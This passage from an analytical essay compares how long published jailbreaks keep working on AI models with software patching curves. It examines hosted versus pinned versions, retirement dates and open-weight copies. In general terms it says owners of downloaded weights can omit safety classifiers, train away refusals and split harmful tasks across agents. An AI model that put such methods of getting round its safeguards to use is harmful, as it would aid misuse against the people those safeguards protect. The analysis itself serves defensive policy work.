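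A larger share of cases stayed open than in the previous year, when 27% were open after 28 days and 5.1% after 364. Yet among the cases that organisations closed, the median time from detection was nine days in both years. Qualys attributes the increase in open cases to workload, since the number of records rose by 78%. It sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that manual work can't keep up, but Verizon also reports that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. None of the models of staggered contracts includes such a queue, but an AI developer might well face one if it had to fix many jailbreaks on a growing number of versions.

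### Which reset pattern fits

With a fixed expiry date, as in Taylor's model, the share of vulnerable machines would fall to zero once the last old copy expired. None of these curves reaches zero. Under Calvo's rule, the same share of the remaining machines would update every day. This fits the first four weeks of the Qualys data closely, at just over 3% a day. If that rate had continued, fewer than 5% of cases would have been open after 91 days and about 0.3% after 182, but the actual figures were 20.6% and 13.4%.

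Older studies described patching with a single constant rate. Nappa and colleagues cite Rescorla's study of a 2002 OpenSSL flaw, which found a half-life of 6.3 days, and one by Ramos that put the half-life of remotely exploitable flaws at 20 to 30 days. A half-life describes the early part of a patching curve well but is badly misleading about the end.

A mixture of fast and slow groups fits better. Suppose 80% of users have an 80% chance of updating each month and the other 20% have a 5% chance. The share still exposed after t months is

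0.8 × 0.2ᵗ + 0.2 × 0.95ᵗ

| Month | Fast group still exposed | Slow group still exposed | Total | Share of remaining users who updated that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 100% | |
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 18.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 5% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 5% |

The overall rate in this example falls from 65% to 5% even though no user becomes slower, because the fast users update and leave the pool. After a few months, only the slow ones remain. The numbers are invented, but the totals are close to Qualys's curve. Economists get a similar long tail when they mix contracts of different lengths.

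A falling rate could mean that there are separate groups of users, or that all users are alike and gradually lose interest as the news fades. Comparisons between users provide evidence of lasting differences. Nappa and colleagues identified 369 security analysts by the specialised tools on their computers. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable copies was 18 days for these analysts, against 45 for all users. The median was 27 days for copies with silent updates and 41 for those with manual updates.

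Events also affect when users patch. Rescorla saw one wave of patching after the 2002 flaw was disclosed and another after the Slapper worm began to exploit it. Each wave was mostly over within two weeks. The second resembles state-dependent pricing, since owners who had ignored the warning patched once the danger became obvious.

### What changes when the developer runs the model

A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user without anyone having to install anything. The nearest software parallels are Windows Update and the hosting companies that updated thousands of servers in a day. A study cited by Nappa and colleagues found that 80% of Windows Update users received a patch within 24 hours of its release. Service-level fixes and moving aliases can take effect at least that fast.

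In one respect, users of pinned model versions are worse off than users of old software. Software companies often repair several product lines at once. For example, Adobe fixed one 2009 flaw in both Reader 8 and Reader 9, so customers could stay on the older line and still get the fix. Nappa and colleagues found no evidence that maintaining parallel lines delayed patches. A developer that promises never to change the weights behind a model name can't repair the old model this way, so its customers have to switch to a new one.

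Moving to a new model is a bigger change than installing most software patches. The Heartbleed fix only added a check on the length of a message, whereas a new model may answer any request differently. Customers on pinned versions could therefore put off switching for longer than server owners put off patching.

A hosted model's retirement date limits how long customers can wait to switch. Suppose the users in the example above were customers of a hosted model and moved to a resistant version at the same rates. If the old version stayed available forever, total exposure would equal 5 months with every customer exposed, and the slow fifth of customers would account for 4 of those months. Retiring the old version after 12 months would cut the total to 2.8 months, and retiring it after 6 would cut it to 2.1.

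Customers leave an old model version at different speeds, as software users do, but when the commitment ends on a fixed date, those who remain have to move, as in Taylor's model. With ordinary software, some users stay on old versions for years. A short commitment gives the most protection to people who would otherwise never upgrade.

### Downloaded copies

Downloaded copies of open-weight models have no retirement date, and the developer can't recall them, so how long a published jailbreak keeps working depends on who runs the copy.

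Some companies host open-weight models for others. They can add service-level fixes or replace the old version with a new one, but the developer of the weights can't make them do either. Two hosts can offer the same file under the same name with quite different protection, so a retest on one is weak evidence about the other.

A business that runs its own copy of an open-weight model inside a product is in much the same position as the owner of a web server. It has to hear about the jailbreak, obtain a better model, test it and install it. The software curves are the best available guide to how long this takes, but they are probably too optimistic, because a file of weights has no built-in updater and a business that has trained the model further on its own data must repeat that work on the new version. Old models can also arrive unnoticed inside other products, as old copies of Reader did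 with printer drivers.

Upgrading helps only if the new version is more resistant to jailbreaks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was no more resistant to the old prompt that worked on every request Struppek and colleagues tried.

The third kind of user is a private individual who wants the model to do something harmful. This person can leave out any classifier, because it is a separate program that runs only if the operator chooses to run it, and can also train the model to stop refusing. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models when attackers can change the weights directly, and the summary published with his talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. He attributed recent improvements in robustness to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers and extra training, neither of which constrains someone who has downloaded the weights.

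Someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't need a published jailbreak, so it hardly matters to them whether one still works. Software patching differs because the owner of a vulnerable server is usually among the victims and has a reason to fix it, while an attacker with a private copy of a model wants to keep it as it is. In the mixture example, such attackers would form a third group whose chance of updating is zero. If they made up 1% of users, total exposure would never fall below 1%.

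The number of old copies still in use is hard to measure. Download counts are a poor guide because one download can supply many machines and nobody reports deletions. A scan like the one for Heartbleed could find models that answer requests over the public internet, but it would miss copies on private computers, which an attacker would be most likely to use.

### Do old models become more dangerous?

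A downloaded model may become more dangerous with age. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders had made progress, and he expected attacks to keep getting more complex. Nobody improves the safeguards of a model stored on a private disk, so each new method makes that model easier to misuse. Attackers may also learn to get more out of the same weights. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* counts elaborate set-ups that split a harmful task between several AI agents as jailbreaks, and people could run old models in set-ups of this kind that were invented after the models came out.

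The usual reply is that attackers have better options. More capable models are more attractive targets for misuse, according to the same essay, and Anthropic's draft severity scale likewise lowers a jailbreak's score as other tools become as capable.

According to *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a jailbreak loses value as safeguards improve, and using it makes discovery and a patch more likely. Neither applies to a saved copy of an open-weight model, because the developer can't block the jailbreak on that copy. Its owner can use the jailbreak as often as they like or keep it for years. But the model won't become more capable in the meantime, although better methods can get more out of it.

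The reply works best for cyberattacks, because an old model becomes much less useful for breaking in once software owners have repaired the flaws it can find. But that usefulness fades slowly. On Qualys's figures, 9% of known-exploited flaws were still open after a year, and an old model would be good enough to attack machines with those flaws.

Biological and chemical weapons fit the first argument better, because no patch can stop instructions that would work today from working in ten years. If a downloadable model could ever give decisive help with such a weapon, every saved copy would keep that ability, and better methods might bring it out of models that seemed harmless at release. A more capable model elsewhere reduces this danger only if people can get the same help from it. If newer models were much better at withholding dangerous knowledge, even from people who held the weights,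 an old copy could be an attacker's best source despite being far behind the newest models in general ability.

Old models have long been good enough for scams, harassment and other abuse that needs little skill, and progress in newer models doesn't make the old ones less useful for it. But so many models can be used this way that recalling any one of them, even if it were possible, would barely reduce the harm.

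Neither argument applies well to an attack on a company's own chatbot. Suppose a shop runs an old open-weight model that can look up customers' orders. Someone who jailbreaks it wants the customers' data, which no other model can supply, however capable it is. The customers stay at risk until the shop replaces the model, restricts what it can look up or adds a filter that works.
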